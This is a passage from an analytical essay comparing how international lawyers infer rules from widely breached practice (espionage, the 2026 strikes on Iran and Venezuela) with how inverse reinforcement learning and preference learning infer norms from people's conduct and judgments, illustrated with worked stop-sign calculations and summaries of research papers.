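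Lawyers at the US Defense Department also rely on silence about publicly known intrusions. In a passage reproduced in CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, they argue that too many states have stayed silent for anyone to conclude that there is a common view prohibiting all such operations. Navarrete and Buchan use silence to reach nearly the opposite result, because they start from existing rules that protect sovereignty and conclude that silence has not created an exception, while the Defense Department's lawyers look for proof of a ban. The evidence can't settle the dispute until lawyers agree on which side has to prove its case. *The Legality of International Espionage* reports that some scholars think the question makes no legal sense.

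Governments deny both torture and espionage, and the two practices differ mainly in how else governments treat them. Governments forbid their own officials to torture, sign treaties against it and denounce it in other countries. They punish foreign spies but run spy agencies of their own, sometimes under laws that authorize spying abroad.

### What a response suggests

A government that departs from a rule can hide the act, deny it, excuse it or claim a right to do it. Others can protest, punish or do nothing. Each response has more than one possible explanation.

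| Response | What it suggests about the rule | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden** | Slight support, since the actor may expect blame | The act only works in secret |
| **Denied** | Some support, since the actor will not defend the act as lawful | Embarrassment or fear of retaliation |
| **Excused** | Strong support for the rule, together with the exception | A habit of making excuses, or an attempt to widen the exception |
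| **Claimed as a right** | A challenge to the rule and possibly the start of a new one | A bluff |
| **Protested** | Support, if the protest calls the act unlawful | Rivalry, or harm to the protester's interests |
| **Punished** | Support, especially if officials punish their own side | Revenge or a show of strength |
| **Ignored** | Possible acceptance of the act, if others knew and had reason to object | Ignorance, indifference or dependence on the actor |

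### How breaches change a rule

Customary law can change through conduct that would once have been unlawful. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice explained that a state's reliance on a new right or an unprecedented exception can help change the law if other states share its view in principle. They may show this by claiming the same right, or by not protesting when the act affects them. As more states act on the claim and accept it as law, the exception becomes part of the rule or replaces it.

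The law of the seabed developed in roughly this way. In a 1945 proclamation, the United States claimed the resources of the continental shelf beyond its coastal waters, where no state had an established right to them. Other states made similar claims instead of resisting. In the North Sea cases, the Court held that the basic articles of the 1958 Convention reflected customary rules that were already accepted or at least emerging. If other governments had protested and made no similar claims, lawyers might now describe the American proclamation as a failed claim to part of the sea.

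An act can be a breach when a state commits it and later turn out to have been the first example of a new rule. The act is the same in either case, so lawyers have to look at whether the state claimed a right and how others responded, and some responses may come years later.

Custom requires states to believe that the law already permits what they are doing. The first state to claim a new right must therefore be mistaken or bluffing, because the law does not yet permit it. In a chapter of Bradley's *Custom's future* (2016), Brian Lepard proposes to solve this problem by defining *opinio juris* as a general belief among states that it would be desirable to have a binding rule now or in the near future. A state can honestly hold that belief before the rule exists, but this definition makes it harder to tell the law from what governments would like it to be.

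Lepard also thinks that custom can and should change fairly quickly. More traditional lawyers want change to be slow, and Lepard cites Karol Wolfke's view that ending an old, settled rule takes more practice, and more uniform practice, than creating a new one. A good argument for the traditional view is that some rules exist because every state is tempted to cheat. If a burst of cheating could repeal such a rule, it would disappear just when states needed it. Peremptory norms are even harder to change, because only a new norm of the same rank can modify them. Repeated torture therefore could not create an ordinary exception to the ban on torture.

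### The attack on Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In the *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2026), the United States said it was defending Americans against Iranian "attacks and ongoing threats", protecting its forces and allies in the region, and keeping trade moving through the Strait of Hormuz. It described the attacks as necessary and proportionate self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and as collective self-defense of Israel, according to McBrien (2026), in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*.

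Article 51 requires states to immediately report measures they take in self-defense, but the letter came ten days after the attack began. In the Nicaragua case, the Court said that a missing report may suggest that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defense. Sending a report is weaker evidence that a state did believe this, because a letter is easy to send.

The Security Council met on the day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran. Iran's representative said the attack met none of the criteria for lawful self-defense, and invoked Article 51 to justify Iran's own strikes on American bases, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Bahrain, which Iran had hit, condemned those strikes and reserved a right to respond under international law. Russia and China called the attack illegal, and the Council could not agree on joint action, according to The Nation Thailand's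 *UN Security Council split as US and Israel defend Iran strikes* (2026). Most members stopped short of explicitly condemning the United States and Israel, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026).

Under paragraph 186, this is fairly strong evidence that the ban on force still exists. The United States and Iran both relied on an exception within the ban, and Russia and China treated the American attack as a breach. A plea does not have to be valid to support the ban, so the American plea would count even if the strikes were an unequivocal violation of the Charter, as Hamilton (2026) called them in *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran*.

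The limits of the self-defense exception are less secure. The Nicaragua case concerned self-defense against an attack that had already happened, and the Court declined to rule on force used against an imminent one. The American letter refers to "ongoing threats" as well as attacks. If other states accept that a continuing threat is enough to justify force, the ban will survive but forbid much less. The muted reaction of most Council members is some evidence that they might accept this, because they knew about the attack and could have objected. But allies of the United States had political reasons to stay quiet, and a state can decline to condemn an attack without agreeing that it was lawful.

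The United States had defended its January operation in Venezuela differently. After its forces struck Caracas and seized President Nicolás Maduro, its UN ambassador called this a "law enforcement operation", as Just Security recorded. According to an analysis from the University of Oxford, American officials largely avoided explaining the attack in legal terms. The political reasons they gave do not establish a new right to use force, just as the policy statements in the Nicaragua case did not establish a right to intervene. But these reasons support the ban on force less than a claim of self-defense would.

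The evidence from Venezuela therefore depends more on how other states reacted. China, Colombia, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and Spain were among those that called the operation an unlawful use of force, according to Newser's *US Hears It From Allies, Foes at UN* (2026). France's UN envoy said that it went against the ban on force, although President Emmanuel Macron had endorsed Maduro's capture, the Inquirer reported. Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) contrasts the Council's response with earlier cases, in which members at least tried to get it to respond to Charter violations even when a permanent member's veto made success unlikely. If states stop objecting to attacks that nobody tries to justify legally, lawyers will find it much harder to call those attacks breaches.

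## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer from widespread wrongdoing?

Lawyers can call a common act a breach because governments make excuses for it and protest when others do it, but a camera at an intersection records no such excuses. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer people's motives from their conduct, so it might distinguish a driver who sees nothing wrong with rolling through a stop sign from one who thinks it wrong but wants to save time. Ordinary driving is equally consistent with both motives. Data on how the drivers behave under varied conditions can distinguish them, but doesn't show why the second driver is reluctant.

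### From conduct to a reward function

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behavior that maximizes a given score, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the score from observed behavior. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who proposed the idea in 1998, gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). A household robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind something brown in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. The robot should infer that coffee is part of what the owner values in the morning.

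The program starts with a description of the situation, called a Markov decision process, that is missing its reward function. The description lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Programmers usually choose some features that might matter, such as seconds of delay or a collision, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The program then has to find the weights.

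It also needs an assumption about how rewards affect choices, because people don't always pick the best action. A common one is

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward).

Actions with higher rewards are more likely, and β sets how much more. At β = 0 people choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the action with the highest reward. For a long sequence of actions, programmers apply the formula to the sequence's total reward. A stop sign involves only one choice, so we can do the calculation by hand.

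Take Tesla's figure that 0.5 percent of drivers stop fully, and set β = 1. The program might begin by giving rolling and stopping the same reward, which predicts that half the drivers will roll. The recordings contain far more rolling than that, so the program raises the reward for rolling until its prediction matches them. This happens when

reward(roll) − reward(stop) = ln(0.995 / 0.005) ≈ 5.29.

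Putting 5.29 back into the formula gives 99.5 percent, so at this stage the reward contains the same information as the frequency that direct imitation copies.

### Two kinds of driver

A reward function becomes more useful than a frequency when it separates the reasons for and against an action. Let *t* be the value of the time a driver saves by rolling, and let *c* be the weight of whatever holds the driver back. The recordings require that

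*t* − *c* = 5.29.

Infinitely many pairs satisfy this. With *t* = 5.29 and *c* = 0, drivers are indifferent to the rule and roll because it saves time. With *t* = 10.29 and *c* = 5, drivers are reluctant to roll, but saving time matters more to them. More recordings from the same intersection wouldn't help us tell these explanations apart, because both predict the same driving.

The two explanations come apart when the temptation changes:

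| Time saved by rolling | Indifferent drivers who roll | Reluctant drivers who roll |
|---|---|---|
| **The usual amount** | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| **Half the usual amount** | 93.4% | 53.7% |
| **None** | 50% | 0.7% |

When drivers have nothing to gain by rolling through, indifferent drivers stop half the time and reluctant drivers stop 99.3 percent of the time. Each full stop under these conditions therefore roughly doubles the odds that drivers are reluctant, and each roll divides those odds by about 75. For the same reason, international lawyers prefer evidence from practice that goes against a state's own interests.

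Varied conditions also make the weight easier to interpret. Suppose a full stop normally takes three seconds. Reluctant drivers value those three seconds at 10.29, so a weight of 5 is worth about a second and a half. They would accept a delay of up to that length to avoid rolling, but would usually roll if stopping took longer. "Reluctant" may therefore be too strong a word for these drivers.

Finding drivers with nothing to gain is harder than it looks in the table. A driver who must wait for crossing traffic saves no time by rolling, but also has a good reason to stop besides the sign. Drivers on an empty road who are early for an appointment might be a better choice, but people who leave home early may also be more careful than others. Researchers need conditions that change the temptation to roll and little else, so a large archive of ordinary driving may be less useful than a small,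 well-designed experiment.

### Duty, taste and fear

Even if researchers find that *c* is 5, they still don't know what it consists of. Drivers may believe they have a duty to stop, or they may fear a ticket. A few may like the pause because it lets them look at their phones.

An example in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) helps show how fear of punishment can be mistaken for a sense of duty. A customer in a shop has $50 and sees a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to them. Buying it leaves the customer $30 better off. Stealing it gains them the full $60, with a penalty of 100 if they get caught. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, stealing is worth 60 − 100*p* on average, which is better than buying when *p* is below 30 percent.

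When half of all thieves in a shop get caught, this customer pays, just as an honest customer does. If the chance of being caught falls to 10 percent, this customer steals, because stealing is now worth 50. A customer whose aversion to stealing lowers that value by 40 would still pay. Researchers can therefore vary the risk of punishment to estimate how much of a person's restraint comes from fear of it.

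The remaining 40 might reflect a moral conviction, a dread of embarrassment or a dislike of stolen things. Researchers could try to vary each of these too, but nobody knows how to remove a person's sense of duty while leaving everything else unchanged. International lawyers have a similar difficulty with states that pay for damage as a favor.

Hart's test for a social rule also depends on how people treat others who break it. If the recordings show only what each driver does at the sign, *c* describes only how that driver weighs their own conduct.

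### How much can behavior reveal?

Researchers have known about this ambiguity since the first IRL algorithms. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that demonstrators always act optimally. They pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere then explains any behavior, because no action is better than any other. To choose among the many reward functions that fit, they favored those with small values and those under which departing from the observed behavior would lose a lot of reward.

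Tie-breakers like these are reasonable when a robot is learning to park but can be harmful when it is learning norms. If neither weight at the stop sign can be negative, the pair with the smallest total is (5.29, 0), which gives the norm no weight. A preference for small weights therefore tends to leave out a rule that most people break, even though including it would fit the data equally well.

The exponential model narrows the possibilities but leaves β unknown. If β were 0.1 instead of 1, the difference in reward would have to be 52.9 to produce the same driving. This mostly changes the units, and the trade-off in seconds stays the same. A negative β is more troubling, because drivers with β = −1 who valued stopping by 5.29 more than rolling would also roll 99.5 percent of the time, reliably choosing what they liked less. Varying the temptation wouldn't distinguish them from drivers who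 prefer rolling, because flipping the sign of both β and every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged.

Nobody believes drivers are like that, but we rule it out using what we already assume about people. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) shows how much depends on such assumptions. It divides an explanation of behavior into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns rewards into actions. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behavior. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't settle which is right, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible one, including one in which people want nothing and just happen to act as they do.

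Despite this result, a researcher can rule out most of the absurd explanations by assuming that people usually prefer what they choose. That assumption is least secure when wrongdoing is widespread, since people may choose something they also condemn. The researcher therefore has to decide how choice relates to approval before looking at the data.

If researchers accept the exponential model and know β, they can determine an agent's reward function up to an added constant by observing the agent in sufficiently different environments. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021) proved this in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choices.

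*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) examines which reward functions different kinds of data leave indistinguishable, and when this matters for what a machine does next. At the stop sign, confusing indifferent drivers with reluctant ones is harmless as long as the car faces the same temptation as the people it watched. But a delivery robot with no deadline has nothing to gain by rolling through. It would stop half the time if it had inferred indifference, and nearly always if it had inferred reluctance.

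Researchers may also use the wrong model of how people choose. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2024) shows that even small mistakes in that model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. One obvious mistake would be to ignore habit. Suppose 90 percent of drivers roll even when they save no time, because they have done it for twenty years. A program that ignores habit would infer that they enjoy rolling, with a value of 2.2, and would not infer a norm against it.

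These problems persist as programs become more capable, because they concern what the recordings contain. Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, still lists the lack of any guarantee about what a system has learned as a central weakness of learning norms from data or trial and error. Alcaraz's own design uses a separate component to reason about norms.

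### Learning constraints

Other researchers look for rules more directly. They assume they know a person's goal, and if the person avoids a quicker or easier way to reach it, they take that as evidence of a constraint. If everyone walks around a lawn when cutting across would be quicker, there is probably a rule against walking on it, or at least some other reason to avoid it, such as mud.

Inverse reinforcement learning works better than counting how often people do things. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) criticizes an earlier counting method as likely to find many constraints that don't exist. People rarely walk to work backwards, so a counting program might infer that walking backwards is forbidden. A program that accounts for people's desire to arrive on time can explain this behavior without a rule, because walking backwards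 is slow.

A hard constraint, one of two kinds, excludes an action completely by giving it zero probability. If drivers were under a hard constraint to stop, a recording of just one driver rolling through would rule the constraint out, even in a town where 99.9 percent of drivers stopped. Programmers can allow for some noise, but they must then choose how many violations to ignore, and no sensible allowance would cover a violation rate of 99.5 percent.

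A soft constraint only imposes a penalty. Glazier and colleagues start with a reward function that describes the person's goal without constraints, then subtract penalties until the result best explains the demonstrations. They have in mind people who break the speed limit in an emergency, for whom a penalty is more realistic than an absolute ban.

At the stop sign, their method would amount to fixing *t*, the value of the time saved, and solving for the penalty *c*, so the answer depends heavily on the *t* that engineers choose. If they set *t* at 10.29, they get a penalty of 5. If they set it at 6, they get 0.71. At 5, the penalty would have to be negative, which the method doesn't allow, so they would find no constraint.

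Even with the right *t*, the penalty falls as violations become more common. With *t* fixed at 10.29, the penalty would be 13.2 if 5 percent of drivers rolled and 10.29 if half did, and it is 5 at 99.5 percent. The penalty correctly measures what holds drivers back, but it is a poor measure of how firmly a community holds its members to the rule, because a community may condemn an act just as strongly after it becomes common. A machine that uses the penalty to decide how much a rule matters will give the least weight to the duties people neglect most.

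Glazier and colleagues tested their method on small grids, where each straight move carried a penalty of 4, each violation carried a penalty of 50, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 10. An agent should therefore make a detour of up to twelve extra straight moves to avoid one violation. The tests thus provide little evidence about communities in which almost everyone finds the violation worthwhile.

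Some important prohibitions can't be inferred from behavior even when people obey them. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) points out that demonstrations don't necessarily show how important it is to avoid certain actions. Recordings of people shopping will contain no stabbings, but stabbing someone wouldn't usually help a person buy groceries, so a learner doesn't need a prohibition to explain why it never happens. A constraint learner can detect only prohibitions that keep people from getting something they want.

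### Mistakes and deliberate breaches

The exponential model treats the choice of a worse action as an error, which is sometimes right. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a chess game. One player usually loses, but it would be wrong to infer that the loser wanted to lose.

Wrongdoing can be deliberate even when the model explains it as a mistake. If only 5 percent of drivers roll through instead of stopping, the model infers that stopping is worth 2.94 more than rolling and treats each roll as a slip. But the drivers who rolled may have looked for a police car, seen none, and gone through because they were late. Rolling was then the better option for them at that moment, so it could be that none of the 5 percent made a mistake.

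Researchers can sometimes tell these explanations apart. Deliberate breaches should become more common when drivers are in a hurry and less common when police are watching. Slips should depend more on distraction or bad visibility. A driver's reaction when a passenger points out the sign may also help, since a driver who missed it may be grateful, while one who ignored it on purpose already knew it was there.

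Ordinary noise can't explain why nearly everyone breaks a rule, because with a positive β, people choose the less rewarding of two actions less than half the time. To describe 99.5 percent of drivers as making a mistake, a programmer would have to add a systematic fault, such as weakness of will. Some drivers may intend to stop and then fail to. But if the programmer adds this fault only because the law says drivers should stop, the program hasn't learned the norm from the drivers.

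Treating the breach as a rational choice has its own drawback. In the reward function of reluctant drivers, a gain of 10.29 outweighs the penalty of 5, so rolling is the best choice. Yet a driver may roll, believe that this was wrong, and accept the ticket as fair. The model can represent the driver's reluctance, but it has no separate way to represent the judgment that the driver shouldn't have rolled, which is what makes the act a breach.

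Obedience can also look like wrongdoing. Arnold and colleagues describe an agent whose duty in a certain state depends on what happened before it got there. The agent obeys perfectly by alternating between two actions. To an IRL program that uses only the current state, each action appears half the time, and no reward function based on that state can reproduce the alternation. Any policy the program derives will break the rules half the time.

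The same team later tested this problem in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018). They simulated a robot that should give care only if the patient's last signal was to consent. At each step, the patient had a 10 percent chance of giving consent and a 10 percent chance of withdrawing it. The patient otherwise sent no signal, so the robot had to remember the last one. In each of 500 trials, the team gave an IRL program 30 demonstrations of correct behavior, each 30 steps long. In every trial, the robot it trained acted wrongly in 30 to 70 percent of the steps.

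An obvious fix is to include the patient's current wishes in the description of the state. Kasenberg and colleagues object that designers would have to know which parts of the past matter, which is almost the same as already knowing the norm. That is a good objection for simple systems, but they accept that a neural network with memory might learn what to remember, so their result doesn't show that every reward learner must fail. However, memory can't supply facts that nobody recorded. If a driver speeds because a passenger is bleeding, a roadside camera records only the speeding, and a learner may count the justified exception as a violation.

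### Learning from bad conduct without copying it

Arnold and colleagues conclude that an IRL agent trained on unethical behavior will learn to behave unethically. In their shop example, a program that adopts the thief's reward function will steal whenever stealing brings more reward. They add that even a program trained on the right behavior in every state may learn what to do but not why. Someone standing in a line can explain that they want a ticket, or that this is how lines work, and the second explanation refers to a norm. The researchers would store norms explicitly and let the machine pursue rewards only in ways those norms allow.

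Kasenberg argues more broadly in the blog post *AI Ethics* that no method of learning from observed behavior can be the only way to teach a machine moral norms, because people don't always do what is right.

Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, argues that a robot can learn from people who behave badly without behaving as they do. The robot has no goals of its own and studies people's choices to find out what they want. Russell imagines a passport official who takes bribes to feed a family and send the children to school. The robot would help pay for the children's schooling rather than start to steal.

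This improves on copying. Russell explains in the essay on beneficial AI that a robot that watches someone make coffee shouldn't start to want coffee. There is no technical obstacle to keeping the person's reward function separate from the machine's objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes assistance games, in which the robot starts out uncertain about what the person wants and the person can teach it. A robot that knew both explanations of the rolling stop were possible could ask the person which was right.

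The separation doesn't solve the problem by itself. A car that serves an indifferent driver has learned that the driver prefers to roll, so it will roll to please the driver, even if it copies nobody. Russell's robot is supposed to respect everybody's preferences, and at a busy crossing the safety of pedestrians would easily outweigh the few seconds saved. On an empty road there may be nobody whose preferences count against rolling, unless people want drivers to obey the sign even there. They might, because drivers sometimes misjudge whether a road is empty. The machine would need evidence of that wish, which the driving doesn't provide.

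Russell's answer also requires the robot to identify motives correctly. An official who takes bribes to pay school fees and one who takes them to buy a boat may behave identically for years. Someone could tell them apart by paying the fees and seeing whether the bribes stop. This is the same experiment as removing the temptation at the stop sign, and it has the same limits. Russell accepts that understanding irrational or weak-willed people will require much better models of human thinking.

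Finally, the robot needs some way to know that taking bribes is wrong. The official's choices reveal a need for money, but they may reveal nothing about whether bribery is wrong. Russell's essay says that robots must filter out value systems incompatible with the general welfare, and tentatively suggests a test based on Kant. A reward function that gives no value to other people's well-being fails this test, because nobody would obtain much reward if everyone had it. The test might rule out a ruthless official's values. It is less likely to rule out rolling stops, since nearly everyone already rolls through stop signs and traffic still moves. The later paper on control lists the preferences of evil individuals as an open problem.

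Russell's best answer is to look at how people respond to conduct as well as the conduct itself. In the talk, he notes that most writing is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it." In the Quanta interview, he mentions who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why. Such records could show that bribery is wrong even in a country where most officials take bribes.

But a learner has to interpret people's reactions as carefully as the original conduct. IRL can treat a reaction as another choice and infer what the person reacting wants. A driver who honks at a car that has stopped too long at a stop sign wants it to move, but may not think the other driver has broken a rule. A program that counted every honk as disapproval could conclude that the rule forbids stopping.

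## Does learning from people's judgments avoid the problem?

Instead of filming drivers, a researcher could show people two clips of the same intersection, one where the car stops fully and one where it rolls through the stop sign, and ask which driver did better. Many people who roll through stop signs themselves would probably pick the driver who stopped. Preference learning uses answers like these to fit a score for each option. The answers are judgments about conduct, so they are closer than footage of people driving to the acceptance that international lawyers look for. How close depends on what the researcher asked and why people answered as they did.

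### Scores from comparisons

Most preference learning relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score, and

P(A preferred to B) = exp(score A) / (exp(score A) + exp(score B)).

Suppose 1,000 people compare the two clips and 800 prefer the full stop. The scores that best fit their answers satisfy

score(stop) − score(roll) = ln(800 / 200) ≈ 1.39.

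This is the exponential formula from inverse reinforcement learning with β = 1. When the data were recordings of driving, rolling came out 5.29 ahead of stopping. Now stopping comes out ahead because the data are people's judgments of drivers.

Developers of language models use the formula to turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give scores that make those choices as probable as possible. They then adjust the language model toward high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

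Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the formula for the ideal result of such training. Writing λ for the strength of the penalty, it is

P(response) ∝ P(response in the base model) × exp(score / λ).

Suppose a base model has learned from ordinary drivers and stops 0.5 percent of the time. With a score difference of 1.39 and λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of stopping by 4, so the model stops about 2 percent of the time. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the model stops 99.98 percent of the time.

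So the trained model still contains the practice, multiplied by the approval, and engineers choose a number that sets which of the two has more influence. Lawyers establish practice and acceptance separately, so they can see where the two differ. Someone who has only the trained model, and finds that it stops half the time, can't tell whether stopping is common and people mildly approve of it, or rare and they strongly approve of it.

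### Predicting what people do

If training on verdicts pulls a model toward what people approve of, the model should get worse at predicting conduct they don't approve of. Shapira and colleagues tested this on 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model and an "aligned" model from the same provider. The aligned model had been trained further, typically on example answers and then on preferences.

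The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of multi-round game. In the bargaining games, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value with each round. In the persuasion games, a seller who knew whether a product was good sent messages to a buyer over 20 rounds, and profited from every sale regardless of quality. In the negotiation games, players negotiated the price of a single item. The fourth kind consisted of two ten-round games, a coordination game and the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do best together by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat.

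For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules and everything that had happened so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice. They compared models in pairs, and the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's actual choices won. After dropping pairs that gave unusable answers or in which both models predicted badly, they report that the base model won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons.

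| Decisions to predict | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining** | 75 | 4 |
| **Persuasion** | 32 | 4 |
| **Negotiation** | 25 | 1 |
| **Repeated matrix games** | 81 | 13 |
| **One-shot matrix games** | 14 | 57 |
| **Lotteries** | 28 | 62 |

The prompt format doesn't explain the difference. Base models still won about five to one when both kinds of model received identical plain text, and when both received the chat format that only the aligned models had been trained on. Asking the models to predict what a human would do, or to answer as a selfish player, changed little.

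The last two rows come from separate data. When people played a matrix game only once, aligned models predicted their choices better by 4.1 to 1, and did so in all 12 types of game. They also better predicted choices between lotteries, which involve no opponent. The same reversal appeared within the longer games. Aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

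These reversals are the best part of the study because they rule out the explanation that extra training damaged the models. Damaged models should have done worse everywhere, but the aligned models did worse only once the players had a history with each other, when people start to retaliate, bluff and hold grudges. The study concludes that the training teaches models the behavior people endorse but makes them worse at capturing how people actually behave.

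I would put it more cautiously if the evidence concerned norms, and the main reason is the word "normative".

Game theorists use it for what a rational player would do, while most people use it for what someone ought to do. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the rational choice for a selfish player is to cheat, but most raters would presumably approve of cooperating. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions correlated more closely with the game theorists' solution than the base models' did, at 0.41 against 0.28 on average. The aligned models may have learned textbook answers as much as the conduct people approve of.

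The study also provides little evidence about obligation. A player who turns down a low offer breaks no rule, and many people would think it fair to punish an opponent who cheated. Nobody asked the participants what the players ought to have done. Since the aligned models had usually been trained on example answers as well as people's preferences, the results don't show how much of the change came from the preferences.

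### Averages and ideals

Related research tests whether models confuse what is common with what is good. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average number of hours of television a person watches a day, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind. The answers averaged 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25 hours, respectively. On 24 of 36 such topics, the first number that came to mind fell on the ideal side of the average. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's samples lean toward the ideal.

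That result is weaker than it looks. GPT-4's spontaneous number was between 2 and 4 for 25 of the 36 topics, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. Most of the averages were higher than that, and most of the ideals were zero. A program that answered 3.3 to every question would have landed on the same side of the average as the ideal 26 times, given the same averages and ideals.

The team's other experiment is more convincing. The researchers invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, each with a grade. The hours averaged about 45. More glubbing earned a better grade in one version and a worse grade in another. GPT-4 reported the average correctly in both versions, but the number it gave spontaneously moved toward the hours with good grades. Because the researchers controlled both the average and the ideal, a bias toward the number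 3 can't explain the shift.

*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 500 topics and 15 models. The pull toward the ideal appeared throughout and was stronger in larger models and in those with RLHF or similar training. When GPT-4 played a doctor, it tended to suggest recovery times shorter than its own estimate of the average.

Anyone who uses a model's answers as evidence of practice should therefore check whether those answers describe what people do or what would be ideal. An ideal isn't necessarily a duty, either. GPT-4's ideal number of lies in a week was zero, and its ideal amount of sleep was 7.7 hours a night. Most people would think that someone who lied had done something wrong, but not someone who slept for seven hours. A shift toward the ideal in a model's answers therefore doesn't show whether people consider that ideal binding.

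### Did the driver break the rule?

Researchers could ask people directly whether someone broke a rule, or ask them only about the facts and let a computer apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two procedures give different results, even though the facts would seem to settle whether the rule was broken.

The researchers made up four rules: an office or school dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they collected 2,000 pictures or comments. Twenty people noted which features each item had without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if a person found any of the three. Another twenty people read the rule and said whether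 the item violated it.

Answers from people who judged only the facts yielded more violations under all four rules. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8 percent of the meals but on only 3.5 percent of the comments. Telling the fact group the purpose of the judgments, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the gap.

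The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items that people had judged as breaking the rule or not. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and found violations where people did not. The drop in accuracy was as large as that from randomizing 20 to 40 percent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer would accuse someone. Calling a medium-sized dog large is harmless, but saying its owner broke the rules may do harm. Similarly, people asked whether a car's wheels stopped turning at a stop sign would probably report more violations than people asked whether the driver broke the rule. The second group's answers might also fit the looser rule that drivers seem to apply to one another.

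These labels are the closest thing so far to a record of breaches. However, the researchers supplied the rules, so the labels show how people apply a rule, not whether they accept it. Someone can agree that a dog violates the pet code and still think the code is ridiculous. In Hart's terms, they can describe what the rule requires without treating it as a standard for their own conduct.

### What "expected" and "descriptive" mean

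Datasets of social norms often let people supply the rules, but then the labels matter a lot. For *NORMBANK*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 155,000 norms by giving people a setting and a behavior and asking when that behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista on shift. Recording these circumstances is useful because a rule's exceptions usually depend on who is acting and where.

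NormBank's labels don't separate duty from common practice, even where the two differ. NormBank defines "expected" as required by duty or anticipated with high probability, and "unexpected" as forbidden, taboo or very unlikely. Waiting in line and carrying an umbrella in the rain can therefore both be "expected", although only waiting in line is a duty. A full stop at an empty intersection is required by duty but very unlikely, so it qualifies as both "expected" and "unexpected".

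Ziems and colleagues say they wanted to describe observable social life. A robot that only needs to avoid startling people in a restaurant may have little need to distinguish duties from habits, but a machine must do so to recognize widespread wrongdoing.

The terms "descriptive" and "normative" can be confusing in this context. Delphi, a system that predicts moral judgments, answers that "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) call their approach descriptive because it describes what people believe to be right and wrong, though the word could suggest that Delphi learned what people do. In their sense, "People think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive claim, whereas "abandoning babies is bad" is prescriptive. They also point out that social scientists use "normative" for whatever most people do, and that smoking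 indoors was once normative in this sense in much of the world.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white Americans, and its answers matched people's labels on 92.8 percent of new examples (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). These judgments record what people approve of, but they don't show how often people do the things they condemn. The 2021 paper lists as an open question how often people say one thing and do another.

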